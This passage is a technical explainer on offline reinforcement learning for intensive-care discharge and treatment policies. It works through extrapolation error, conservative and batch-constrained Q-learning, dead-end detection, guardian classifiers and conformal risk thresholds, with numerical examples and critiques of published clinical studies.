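With 400 states, developers can count the discharges from each state and apply a wider margin where there are few. When the state is a list of continuous measurements, hardly any two patients match exactly, so counting no longer works. Developers then usually train a neural network to estimate each action's Q-value from the measurements. The network gives a Q-value for discharge even for patients so ill that clinicians never send them to the ward. It extrapolates that value from the patients who were discharged, most of whom were well.

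Several training methods reduce this danger by keeping the policy close to the decisions in the records. Some forbid actions that clinicians rarely took, while others lower the estimated values of those actions.

### How Q-learning overrates untried actions

Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Q-learning uses the network's current estimates to compute a target

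$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and adjusts the network so that $Q(s,a)$ moves closer to $y$. It repeats this many times over all the records. The reward and the next state come from the records, but the maximum covers both actions in the next state, including the one the clinicians did not take.

Suppose the patient in the next state is very ill, and the true risk that discharge would fail is 60%. Under the cost rule of Lejarza and colleagues, a discharge with failure risk $p$ has a value of $-38p$, so discharge is worth −22.8, while keeping the patient is worth −12. No patient this ill was ever discharged, so the network extrapolates from healthier ones, estimates the risk at 10% and values discharge at −3.8. The maximum value is then −3.8 when it should be −12.

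The error spreads to earlier states. If patients in some earlier state always reach this one half a day later, keeping them seems to be worth $-1 + 0.95 \times (-3.8) = -4.6$, when the true figure is −12.4. The error shrinks by only 5% with each step back, from 8.2 to 7.8 one step earlier and 4.9 ten steps (five days) earlier. More records of the earlier states don't help, because every target includes the same wrong estimate. The resulting policy can be perverse. If a patient in the earlier state has a 16% risk, discharging them now is worth −6.1, but the policy keeps them because waiting seems to be worth −4.6, and then discharges them once they are very ill.

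Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. They demonstrated it with a simulated robot that learns to hop. One program learned by trial and error for a million steps. A second program used the same algorithm and the same data but never chose an action itself, and it did much worse in every trial. When they gave the offline program a million steps from an expert instead, it soon began choosing actions the expert did not take, and its value estimates grew without limit. So a record of good decisions doesn't protect against the error, and may make it worse because it contains so few bad decisions to learn from.

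Fujimoto and colleagues add that the error can arise even for actions in the records. A few examples give a biased estimate of what follows an action, and training fits the network mostly to the common cases.

### Records with no examples of withheld care

If clinicians nearly always give a treatment to the sickest patients, the records can't show what happens without it. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) discuss a sepsis policy that Raghu and colleagues published in 2017. The policy was trained with a reward that penalised high SOFA scores, and it recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis. In the records, these patients had received aggressive treatment, and their high scores produced low rewards. With no untreated patients for comparison, the program could not learn that withholding treatment would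 have been worse.

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a related result from 21,189 ICU stays in MIMIC-III. The model has 200 states and 30 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. A policy that gives every patient the least fluid and no blood-pressure drugs had an estimated value not significantly different from that of the clinicians' policy. Doing almost nothing for patients in septic shock is unlikely to be as good as treating them, so the model probably could not detect the harm. Liu and colleagues explain that confounding by indication biases the policy towards less treatment when sicker and healthier patients share a state. They reduced the problem by building states whose patients had more similar treatments and outcomes, though some mixing remained.

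Discharging a patient to the ward means withholding intensive care itself. The network's training data include thousands of very ill patients who stayed in intensive care, many of whom did badly, and hardly any who left. Its predictions for a very ill patient on the ward therefore depend mostly on how it extrapolates.

### Allowing only actions that clinicians take often enough

Batch-constrained Q-learning trains an additional network to predict what clinicians would do, then removes the actions they rarely take. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give a version for problems with a short list of actions. An action $a$ remains available only if

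$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)} > \tau$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the estimated share of patients in state $s$ for whom clinicians choose $a$, and $\tau$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The policy takes the available action with the highest Q-value. The same restriction applies to the maximum in the target, so an action nobody tried can no longer raise the value of earlier states. With $\tau = 0$ the method is ordinary Q-learning, and with $\tau = 1$ it imitates the clinicians.

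Researchers tested the batch-constrained method on Atari games, using 10 million recorded steps from a partly trained program. The other offline methods did not beat that program. The batch-constrained method matched or beat it, even when the program's random moves were removed. Its inventors compare the method to robust imitation.

Suppose clinicians discharge 1.5% of very ill patients at each 12-hour step. The ratio of discharging to not discharging is 0.015/0.985, or about 0.015, so a threshold of 0.3 blocks the discharge. Suppose they also discharge only 15% of patients who are ready to leave, because beds on the ward are slow to open up. That ratio is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, so the threshold blocks this discharge too. With only two actions, a threshold of 0.3 allows the policy to discharge a patient only if clinicians discharge at least 23% of such patients at each step. If clinicians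 don't reach that rate in any state, the policy never discharges anyone.

The ratio also depends on the length of the step. The table assumes that each patient's chance of discharge is constant over time.

| Step length | Ratio for the very ill patient | Ratio for the ready patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| 4 hours | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 12 hours | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 24 hours | 0.031 | 0.38 |

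A threshold of 0.3 allows the ready patient to be discharged with 24-hour steps but not with 12-hour steps. With one-hour steps, the ready patient's ratio is about the same as the very ill patient's with 12-hour steps. The builders therefore can't copy a threshold from a study of drug doses, where some dose is chosen at every step. With 12-hour steps, a threshold of 0.1 would allow discharge for the ready patient but not for the very ill one, but the builders should check it against the discharge rates in their own records.

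The ratio is also a poor measure of how much evidence there is. If the records contain 10,000 steps from patients like the very ill one, 1.5% is 150 discharges, enough to estimate the failure rate fairly well. If they contain 20 steps from patients like the ready one, 15% is only three discharges. A threshold of 0.1 blocks the discharge with 150 examples and allows the one with three, so it would be sensible to require a minimum number of similar discharges as well.

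The method also can't find the best action in a state if the recorded policy never takes it there, however many records there are (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

### Lowering the value of rare actions

Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the Q-values of rare ones. It adds a penalty to the usual training error. For one state, leaving out a term that controls the choice of $\mu$, the network minimises

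$$\alpha \sum_a \big(\mu(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)\,Q(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - y(s,a)\big)^2$$

Here $y(s,a)$ is the average target, $\mu$ is the probability with which the penalty samples each action, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

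If the penalty samples both actions equally, $\mu$ is 0.5. For the very ill patient, the multiplier on $\alpha$ for discharge is $0.5/0.015 - 1$, or about 32, and the multiplier for keeping the patient is $0.5/0.985 - 1$, or about −0.5. The method therefore lowers the value of discharge a great deal and slightly raises the value of keeping the patient. For the ready patient, the multipliers are 2.3 for discharge and −0.4 for keeping.

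Whether this corrects the error depends on $\alpha$. The network valued discharging the very ill patient at −3.8 and keeping them at −12. With $\alpha = 0.1$, these values become −7.0 and −11.95, so the policy still discharges the patient. Ignoring penalties at later steps, it keeps the patient once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.25. If the ready patient has a 4% risk that waiting would not change, the policy discharges them as long as $\alpha$ is below about 1.75. Above that, keeping them forever has a higher value. The safe range in this example is therefore about 0.25 to 1.75, and it would change with the scale of the rewards. With one-hour steps, the multiplier for the ready patient's discharge would be 36, which is higher than the very ill patient's multiplier with 12-hour steps.

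In practice $\mu$ usually isn't fixed. Levine and colleagues explain that choosing $\mu$ during training to maximize the penalty puts it mainly on actions with high Q-values. If discharge has a much higher Q-value than keeping the patient in hospital, and $\mu$ for discharge approaches 1, the multiplier for the very ill patient rises to about 66.

The method's main attraction is that, with a suitable $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is guaranteed to be no higher than its true value. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a proof that this guarantee holds for every policy only if the subtracted shares are the clinicians' own. The proof does not account for sampling error or errors in the network. The guarantee also covers the policy's average value rather than the value of each action, so the method can raise the value of keeping a patient in the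 unit. That matters for discharge because the model of Lejarza and colleagues already overvalues keeping patients by leaving out deaths in the unit.

*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how far the estimate falls below the true value, apart from approximation errors. The gap grows with

$$\sum_a \frac{\big(\hat\pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

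where $\hat\pi$ is the new policy. In the very ill patient's state, this is 0.015 for a policy that keeps everyone and about 66 for one that discharges everyone. A policy that mostly copies the clinicians pays almost nothing, even where they are wrong. In the same paper's tests on simulated robots, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random decisions in the records increased.

### Learning without evaluating untried actions

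Implicit Q-learning, from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), removes the maximum from the target altogether. While learning values, it never evaluates an action unless the records contain it. It trains three networks, which minimise the following losses, as given in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) with slightly different symbols:

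$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\kappa - \mathbf{1}_{Q(s,a) < V(s)}|\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))^2\big]$$

$$L_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big) \log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

The first loss uses the value of the next state, $V(s')$, in place of the maximum. The second loss fits $V$ to the Q-values of recorded actions, giving weight $\kappa$ to Q-values above $V$ and $1 - \kappa$ to those below it. At $\kappa = 0.5$, $V$ is the average Q-value of the actions clinicians took, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded action. The third loss trains the policy to imitate recorded decisions, with more weight on those whose Q-values are above $V$. A higher $\beta$ increases that weight.

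For the ready patient, the value of discharge is −1.52 and that of waiting half a day is −2.44. With discharge in 15% of the records, $V$ rises from −2.30 at $\kappa = 0.5$ to −2.17 at 0.7, −1.88 at 0.9 and −1.57 at 0.99. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that a policy can improve on the records without maximising over unsupported actions.

But an action with only three examples still counts as recorded, and the losses include no penalty for having so few. Suppose a few lucky discharges make discharging very ill patients look eight half-days better than keeping them. At $\beta = 1$, the policy discharges 98% of these patients unless the developers cap the weights. At $\beta = 0.1$, it discharges only 3% of them, but it also discharges only 16% of the ready patients, barely more than clinicians do. No single $\beta$ handles both kinds of patient well, so the developers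 would still need smoothing or bounds for small counts.

### Penalties for uncertainty

One can also subtract a penalty based directly on how uncertain an estimate is. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses the simplest version, which works with a table of states:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

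The penalty $b(s,a)$ depends on how many times the state-action pair $(s,a)$ appears in the records. It serves the same purpose as the margins in robust planning. When measurements are continuous, this count is not available, so developers need a substitute.

A common substitute is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. Liu and colleagues resampled their patients 100 times and recomputed the Q-values each time. Each run took only minutes because their table had 6,000 entries, whereas deep-learning studies sometimes use as few as five models. They showed clinicians which doses were about as good as the best one, which were significantly worse, and which did not appear in the records, rather than recommending a single dose. A discharge tool could similarly display "no comparable discharges" instead of a score.

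But resampling can miss the most dangerous cases. If three patients were discharged from some state and all did well, every resample that includes any of them shows no failures, so the models all rate discharge from that state as safe. Liu and colleagues rated 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions as suboptimal with 99% confidence, but they acknowledge that resampling can't detect biases in the data.

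A different mistake is to penalise a decision because its outcomes vary. Suppose half of 1,000 discharges from one state failed. The next patient's outcome is very uncertain, but the failure rate is known to within about three percentage points. If all three discharges from another state succeeded, the outcomes haven't varied, but the failure rate is far less certain. A penalty based on the spread of outcomes would be larger for the first state, even though there is far more evidence about it.

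### Ventilator settings

DeepVent is one of the best-known clinical uses of conservative Q-learning. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained it on MIMIC-III to choose ventilator settings every four hours for up to 72 hours. The state has 36 variables. Each action sets the size of each breath, the share of oxygen, and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. Each setting has seven levels, so there are 343 possible actions. The final reward is +1 if the patient survives 90 days and −1 otherwise, with small rewards along the way for changes in a modified APACHE II score, a measure of illness severity.

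They compared DeepVent with double deep Q-learning, a standard method with no penalty for rare actions. The standard method often recommended breaths above 15 ml per kg of ideal body weight, which clinicians rarely used and which other studies link to lung injury and death. Most of DeepVent's recommendations were between 5 and 7.5 ml per kg. The standard method's average estimated value was above 1, although the reward for survival is at most 1, and it was even higher for the quarter of patients with at least one extreme measurement. DeepVent's average stayed below 1 in both groups. This is good evidence that methods trained on clinical records can overestimate values and that the penalty reduces the overestimation. It doesn't show that DeepVent's values are right, since a value can be below 1 and still be too high.

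Fitted Q-evaluation gave DeepVent a score of 0.743, compared with 0.502 for the physicians. But a program that only imitated the physicians scored 0.572, which is 29% of the way from the physicians' score to DeepVent's. The physicians' score comes from their patients' actual outcomes and the other scores come from a model, so part of the apparent gain may reflect the scoring method. The imitator may also have done slightly better than the physicians by leaving out their unusual decisions.

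The best discount factor in training was 0.75 per step. For a patient ventilated for all 72 hours, survival then counts for less than 1% of its full value at the first decision, so early settings depend mostly on the short-term score. The published formula also rewards a rise in the severity score, which means the patient is getting worse. This is probably a misprint, but a developer who copied the formula as written would reward deterioration.

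### When the right action is rare

Penalising rare actions works badly if clinicians seldom do the right thing. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues studied this in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), using 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. The policies chose among 13 options, such as raising a dose or adding a drug. The most common option made up 64.0% of decisions and the least common 0.01%. Doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where blood sugar was above target, possibly because they lacked time or specialist experience.

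Conservative Q-learning with $\alpha = 1$ reproduced this habit. Nambiar and colleagues tried a weaker penalty and also resampled the training records so that all actions were equally common.

| Policy | Agrees with doctors | Intensifies treatment when blood sugar is above target | Follows the age limit for one drug class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | 98.1% |
| Conservative, $\alpha = 1$ | 62.5% | 37.8% | 98.7% |
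| Conservative, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 50.7% | 57.5% | 98.4% |
| Conservative, balanced records | 41.3% | 76.1% | 93.1% |
| Double deep Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

Balancing doubled the rate of intensification, but the policy then broke the age limit as often as double deep Q-learning did. A higher rate isn't necessarily better, because double deep Q-learning reached 97.5% by changing nearly everyone's treatment. The researchers estimated, by reweighting old records, that balancing also gave the best health outcomes, scoring 5.7 compared with 3.7 for $\alpha = 1$. In a second test on 18,923 ICU stays with sepsis, the scores were 0.210 with balanced records and 0.203 with $\alpha = 0.1$, a difference well within the variation between runs.

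Balancing the data for discharge would weaken the protection against sending very ill patients home. Suppose 5% of recorded steps are discharges, and the developers resample them to make up half. The very ill patient's apparent chance of discharge rises from 1.5% to 22%, and the multiplier on the penalty falls from 32 to 1.2, although resampling adds no new patients. In diabetes, the rare action was often one that doctors should have taken more, whereas discharge from a severe state is rare mostly because it is dangerous. Developers who want to correct slow discharge could weaken the penalty only for patients whom clinicians have separately judged ready to leave.

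### Weaning patients from a heart pump

The recent study closest to the discharge problem is about when to reduce support from a pump that helps a failing heart. Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, used records from 379 patients, averaging 65.5 hours each. Their policies chose one of eight pump levels every hour. As with discharge, the records contain few examples of the dangerous choice, which here is a low pump level for an unstable patient.

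Tumay and colleagues report that standard penalties became "over-conservative and unstable" on these data. They argue that uncertainty penalties confuse natural variation between patients with a lack of records, and so discourage actions that are well supported but have variable results. Their alternative, called CORMPO, estimates how densely the records cover each combination of state and action, $p(s,a)$, and changes the reward to

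$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\big(c - \log p(s,a)\big)$$

where $c$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This depends on how many similar examples there are rather than on the share of patients who received the action, so it avoids the problem of the 150 discharges and the three. But it also gives a bonus to combinations denser than the threshold, and so rewards the policy for following common practice.

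They scored the policies in a simulator that they had trained on data from the same patients, over six hours at a time. Higher numbers are better in the first and third numeric columns.

| Policy | Patient stability | Size of pump changes | Weaning while stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Imitation of clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| No penalty (MBPO) | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
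| Uncertainty penalty (MOPO) | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| Penalty on unsupported values (SVR) | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| Density penalty (CORMPO) | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

The uncertainty penalty clearly reduced weaning, from 0.147 to 0.042, which supports the claim that the penalty was too conservative. The evidence on stability is weaker, because the drop from 0.420 to 0.373 is much smaller than the variation between training runs. In a separate test on simulated records, adding noise cut the stability score by 10.6% with the uncertainty penalty, 4.0% with no penalty and 0.1% with the density penalty. None of the standard methods matched the clinicians on stability.

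The advantage of the density penalty is also uncertain. The simulator was trained on the same sparse records, so it is probably least reliable when a policy lowers the pump too soon. Six simulated hours also can't show whether a patient survived or needed the pump again. The researchers designed the clinical measures themselves, and intensive care doctors had not yet reviewed them. Abiomed, which makes heart pumps of this kind, partly funded the work and employs one of the researchers.

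### Habits and confounded choices

All these methods treat clinicians' past decisions as a guide to what is safe. If a hospital is slow to discharge patients who are ready, its records contain few early discharges, and the methods discourage them. If it often sends patients out at night to free beds, night discharges are common in its records, and the methods penalize them little or not at all. A policy trained on another hospital's records would learn that hospital's habits instead. To see how much the policy depends on these habits, developers can train it with several penalty strengths and ask clinicians to review the cases where its recommendation changes.

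Staying close to the records doesn't remove confounding either. In the earlier bedside example, the records made discharge look much safer than it would be for the whole group. Clinicians discharged 20% of those patients, so the ratio for batch-constrained Q-learning is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.1, the method allows discharge. Conservative Q-learning applies a multiplier of only 1.5, and implicit Q-learning uses the recorded discharges without adjustment.

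The policy in that example is also further from clinical practice than it appears. Clinicians discharged 90% of the patients who looked well and 2.5% of those who looked ill, but the state doesn't record how patients looked. Discharge was nearly as rare for those who looked ill as for the very ill patient, whose discharge the same threshold would have blocked. The penalty can't reflect a difference missing from the records, so protecting these patients requires either adding a bedside assessment to the state or setting an explicit limit on discharge that doesn't depend on how often clinicians chose it.

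## Adding explicit limits for high-risk patients

Training scores a policy on its average result, so a small group of patients can do much worse without lowering the score. Suppose clinicians discharge 1,000 patients, of whom 950 are ordinary patients with a 6% failure rate and 50 are frail patients whom they keep until their risk falls to 10%. A new policy is more careful with the ordinary patients, whose failure rate falls to 4%, but it discharges the frail patients two days earlier, when their risk is 30%. Total failures fall from 62 to 53, so the average improves from 6.2% to 5.3% even though the frail patients' risk triples.

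Raising the penalty for failure may not help high-risk patients, because the model may underestimate their risk or fail to distinguish them from other patients. An explicit limit blocks certain recommendations regardless of their effect on the average outcome.

### Dead-ends

In 2021, most researchers in this field were looking for the best treatment. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* that records with too little data to identify the best treatment may still show which treatments to avoid. They define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever staff do. In a rescue state, by contrast, the patient will recover if staff make the right choice at every later step.

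They compute two value functions from the same records. For $Q_D$, the reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. For $Q_R$, it is +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither uses discounting, so both can be read as probabilities: $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable chance of death after action $a$, and $Q_R(s,a)$ is the highest achievable chance of recovery. The limit on the policy is

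$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

where $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy chooses $a$. Suppose a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to a dead-end, and otherwise leads to a state where 10% of patients die even with the best care. Then $-Q_D$ is $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37$, and the policy may choose the treatment at most 63% of the time. This also satisfies the basic requirement that the probability should not exceed one minus the chance of a dead-end, here 70%.

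If every stay ends in either death or recovery, $Q_R$ equals $1 + Q_D$ and adds no information. Fatemi and colleagues train a separate network for each because both make errors, and they use $Q_R$ to confirm the estimates from $Q_D$.

The rule suits a choice among many treatments better than a choice between keeping and discharging a patient. A policy that always chooses the same action in a state gives that action probability 1, which the rule allows only if the action carries no risk. Suppose 50% of patients in some state would die if kept and 70% would die if discharged. The rule would allow keeping at most 50% of the time and discharging at most 30% of the time. Since the probabilities of the two actions must add up to 100%, no policy could follow the rule. For discharge decisions, the builders would need a fixed threshold on $Q_D$ instead.

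### Flags in sepsis patients

Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. The data had 44 variables in 4-hour steps and 25 treatments, each a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The networks flagged a treatment red when $Q_D$ fell to −0.25 and $Q_R$ to 0.75, and yellow at −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a state rather than a treatment, they used the median value over all 25 treatments, because the highest value is more likely to be an extrapolation error.

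The test set contained 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. At 24 hours before death, the red thresholds flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to the patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, the method classed 2.7% of the patients who died as in a dead-end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. If those percentages apply to the whole test set, they amount to about eight patients who died and five who lived. A flag this early is a reason to look at the patient again, but it's far from proof that treatment is futile. Longer-lasting flags were more reliable. About a third of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

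The researchers also aligned 151 patients by the time of their first flag. The estimated values dropped 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments given at that point scored well below the five best-scoring ones. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that better treatments were available. But doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs rose sharply at the same point. If clinicians raised the doses because the patients were deteriorating, confounding by indication could explain the low scores. The patients' similar SOFA scores beforehand don't rule this out.

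The outcome definitions cause a further problem for discharge. Fatemi and colleagues count leaving intensive care as recovery, so a patient who dies on the ward the next day may count as a success. They define death as the last record of a patient who died, which can come after staff have withdrawn life support. A network trained on such records could learn that a condition is hopeless because clinicians stopped treating it. Anyone building a discharge policy would have to count unsuccessful discharges and deaths in the unit as the bad outcomes, and treat withdrawal of care separately. Fatemi and colleagues did not validate the method at another hospital or check how it performs across demographic groups, and they warn against using it to deny anyone treatment.

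### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) used networks to estimate the whole distribution of results for each action. They replaced the average in each value function with the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of results, for example the worst 10%, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The CVaR can never be higher than the ordinary average, so the limit on the policy becomes stricter.

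The effect is easy to calculate when the only results are death (−1) and survival (0). If the chance of death is $p$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = -\min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a 4% risk scores −0.4, and risks of 10% and 60% both score −1. If the estimates were perfect, the tail would therefore add no information beyond the risk itself, and using it would amount to setting a more cautious threshold. But the estimates are imperfect, and a network that learns the whole distribution may simply learn better.

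The test used hourly data on 6,188 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. The new method raised warnings 10 hours earlier on average than the original. It also separated patients who died from survivors better, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. But adding just the penalty from conservative Q-learning to the original method raised its score to 0.77, so the distribution added little beyond that. Survivors were also flagged earlier, by a similar margin, so some of the extra warning time came from a more sensitive alarm, which would mean more false alarms on a ward.

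Killian and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were starting to apply the method with clinicians, but that it needed more validation before use. Other researchers have since built limits into the policy itself, so that it avoids certain recommendations instead of raising an alarm.

### Limiting where a policy may lead

Penalties on rare actions don't stop a series of common actions from taking a patient into a condition that the records barely cover. For example, keeping a patient in intensive care for another half-day is always a common action. But a policy that does so for 40 days, when clinicians would have discharged the patient on day 10, will eventually rely on predictions based on hardly any examples.

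Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, address this with a "guardian". This is a classifier that decides whether a combination of state and action lies inside the region the records cover. Training then solves

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_g(\pi) \le c_g, \quad V_j(\pi) \le c_j$$

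$V_r$ is the expected reward, and $V_g$ is the expected number of steps outside the covered region, with later steps discounted. Each $V_j$ is the same kind of count for steps that violate a clinical limit. Yan and colleagues required oxygen saturation of at least 92% and urine output of at least 0.5 ml per kg per hour. The heart pump study also measured how densely the records cover each combination, but it subtracted a penalty from the reward, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. This method instead caps $V_g$, though individual steps outside the region remain possible.

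Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays inside the covered region for a set number of steps, meets the clinical limits, and does nearly as well as the best policy that meets them. The proof assumes that the density of the records changes smoothly and stays above some minimum throughout the region. They call the minimum density a strong assumption in general. They also say that part of their argument that the limits hold for real patients, and not only in the learned model, is heuristic.

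The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. For 95% confidence and a margin of one percentage point, the published formula requires only 13 records. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for such proofs, would require about 15,000, so the formula probably squares the wrong term. The bound on the error in the policy's value needs far more records. It includes the width of the density estimate raised to the 28th power, because the model has two doses and 13 state variables, which count twice. At a width of 0.5, that part of the bound drops below 1 only with about 800 million records, while the study had fewer than 400,000 time steps. The version tested in the study also uses a simpler classifier than the one in the proof.

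They trained and tested the policies on 18,923 ICU stays with sepsis from MIMIC-III.

| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| Model-based, clinical limits only | under 0.01% | none |
| Model-based, guardian only | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| Model-based, guardian and clinical limits | 54.9% | 1.38% |

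The "model-based" policies were trained by trial and error in a simulator that predicts a patient's next state from similar past patients. Without the guardian, their decisions almost never matched clinicians', and their simulated patients became too unstable for a mortality estimate. This is good evidence that the guardian prevents a serious failure. The 78% drop in estimated mortality, from 6.32% to 1.38%, is much weaker evidence because the estimate comes from the same kind of simulator that trained the policy, so a policy that exploited the simulator's errors would also score well. The guardian didn't help every method. With it, conservative Q-learning's decisions moved closer to clinicians', but its estimated mortality went up.

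Compared with clinicians, the policy with both kinds of limit had about half as many low-oxygen states and about a fifth fewer low-urine states. The conservative Q-learning policies also had fewer low-oxygen states but more low-urine ones, so a policy can look safer on one clinical limit and be more dangerous on another.

### Calibrating a risk threshold

A simpler approach is to predict each patient's risk and block recommendations when that risk exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set the threshold. The developers set aside $n$ past cases, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th lowest score. A new case from the same population then has at least a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold, whatever model produced the scores.

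Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management*, applied this idea to care coordination, where staff decide whom to phone, visit or refer. The data came from their employer, Waymark, which serves patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It covered 168,126 patients and 2.77 million decisions. A model predicted the chance of an emergency visit or unplanned admission soon after each decision. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the risk threshold was 3.8%, and the policy learned only from decisions below it.

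The harm rate was 1.82% over all decisions and 1.15% among the 87.9% that the threshold classed as safe. The blocked decisions therefore had a harm rate of about 6.7%, but more than half of all harmful events came after decisions the threshold allowed. The threshold did not prevent any harm in these data. The risk model scores the patient's situation and not the action, so the lower rate shows only that the model can identify patients who are already at higher risk.

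The 90% is the share of cases the threshold lets through, not the share that do well. In a unit where every patient had at least a 40% risk of a failed discharge, a threshold set this way would still let through about nine in ten cases.

For discharge, the builders can instead calibrate on past discharges that failed. They sort 99 of these by predicted risk and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. A new failed discharge from the same population then has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, so the limit catches 90% of failures on average. It may also block many safe discharges, which the builders have to count separately.

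### Why average coverage misses small groups

A guarantee for the whole population may not hold for each group within it. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin disease classifier for a population that is 95% white and 5% black. The classifier could be right for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients and still meet a 90% target. Similarly, a discharge limit could miss 38% of failures in a group that accounts for one failure in 20 and 8% in everyone else, and still miss less than 10% overall.

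Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, looked for such gaps in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. They compared thresholds calibrated on everyone with thresholds calibrated separately for each group. They found that a standard method fell short for the high-risk group in 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, model and target. In their abstract, they attribute all 57 to the population-wide thresholds, but those thresholds did not fall short in many of the cases they list, so the count seems to include both methods. Under the population-wide thresholds, coverage was 6.1 percentage points too low on average for groups at high clinical risk, while demographic groups had no average shortfall.

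They identify two causes. The first is that some groups have more extreme errors than the rest, so a threshold that suits everyone else is wrong for them, and more data doesn't help. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but the second cause is that some groups are too small for it. A group needs at least nine calibration cases for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. With five failed discharges in a group, even a threshold at the lowest score would miss one new failure in six. Zhong and colleagues combine the two approaches and borrow extra calibration cases, which restored coverage for nearly every high-risk group. For the patients with the most severe dementia, this made the forecast ranges about twice as wide at the 90% target. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) also reports that finer calibration often gives much less informative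 predictions.

The Waymark researchers tried separate thresholds in a follow-up, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Any group with fewer than 200 calibration cases used the common threshold, so the smallest groups got no protection of their own. In one version, the researchers capped each group's harm rate at two percentage points above the target. The overall harm rate was below 2%, so the cap allowed more than 99% of decisions. A tolerance like this should be small compared with the risk it is meant to limit.

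### One patient and four limits

A 74-year-old man is recovering from pneumonia. The records contain 25 discharges of similar patients, two of which failed, so his estimated risk is 8%. Another half-day in hospital would lower it to 6%. Under the cost rule of Lejarza and colleagues, with $g(UD) = 2$, the cost is 3.04 for discharge and 3.17 for waiting, so the policy recommends discharge.

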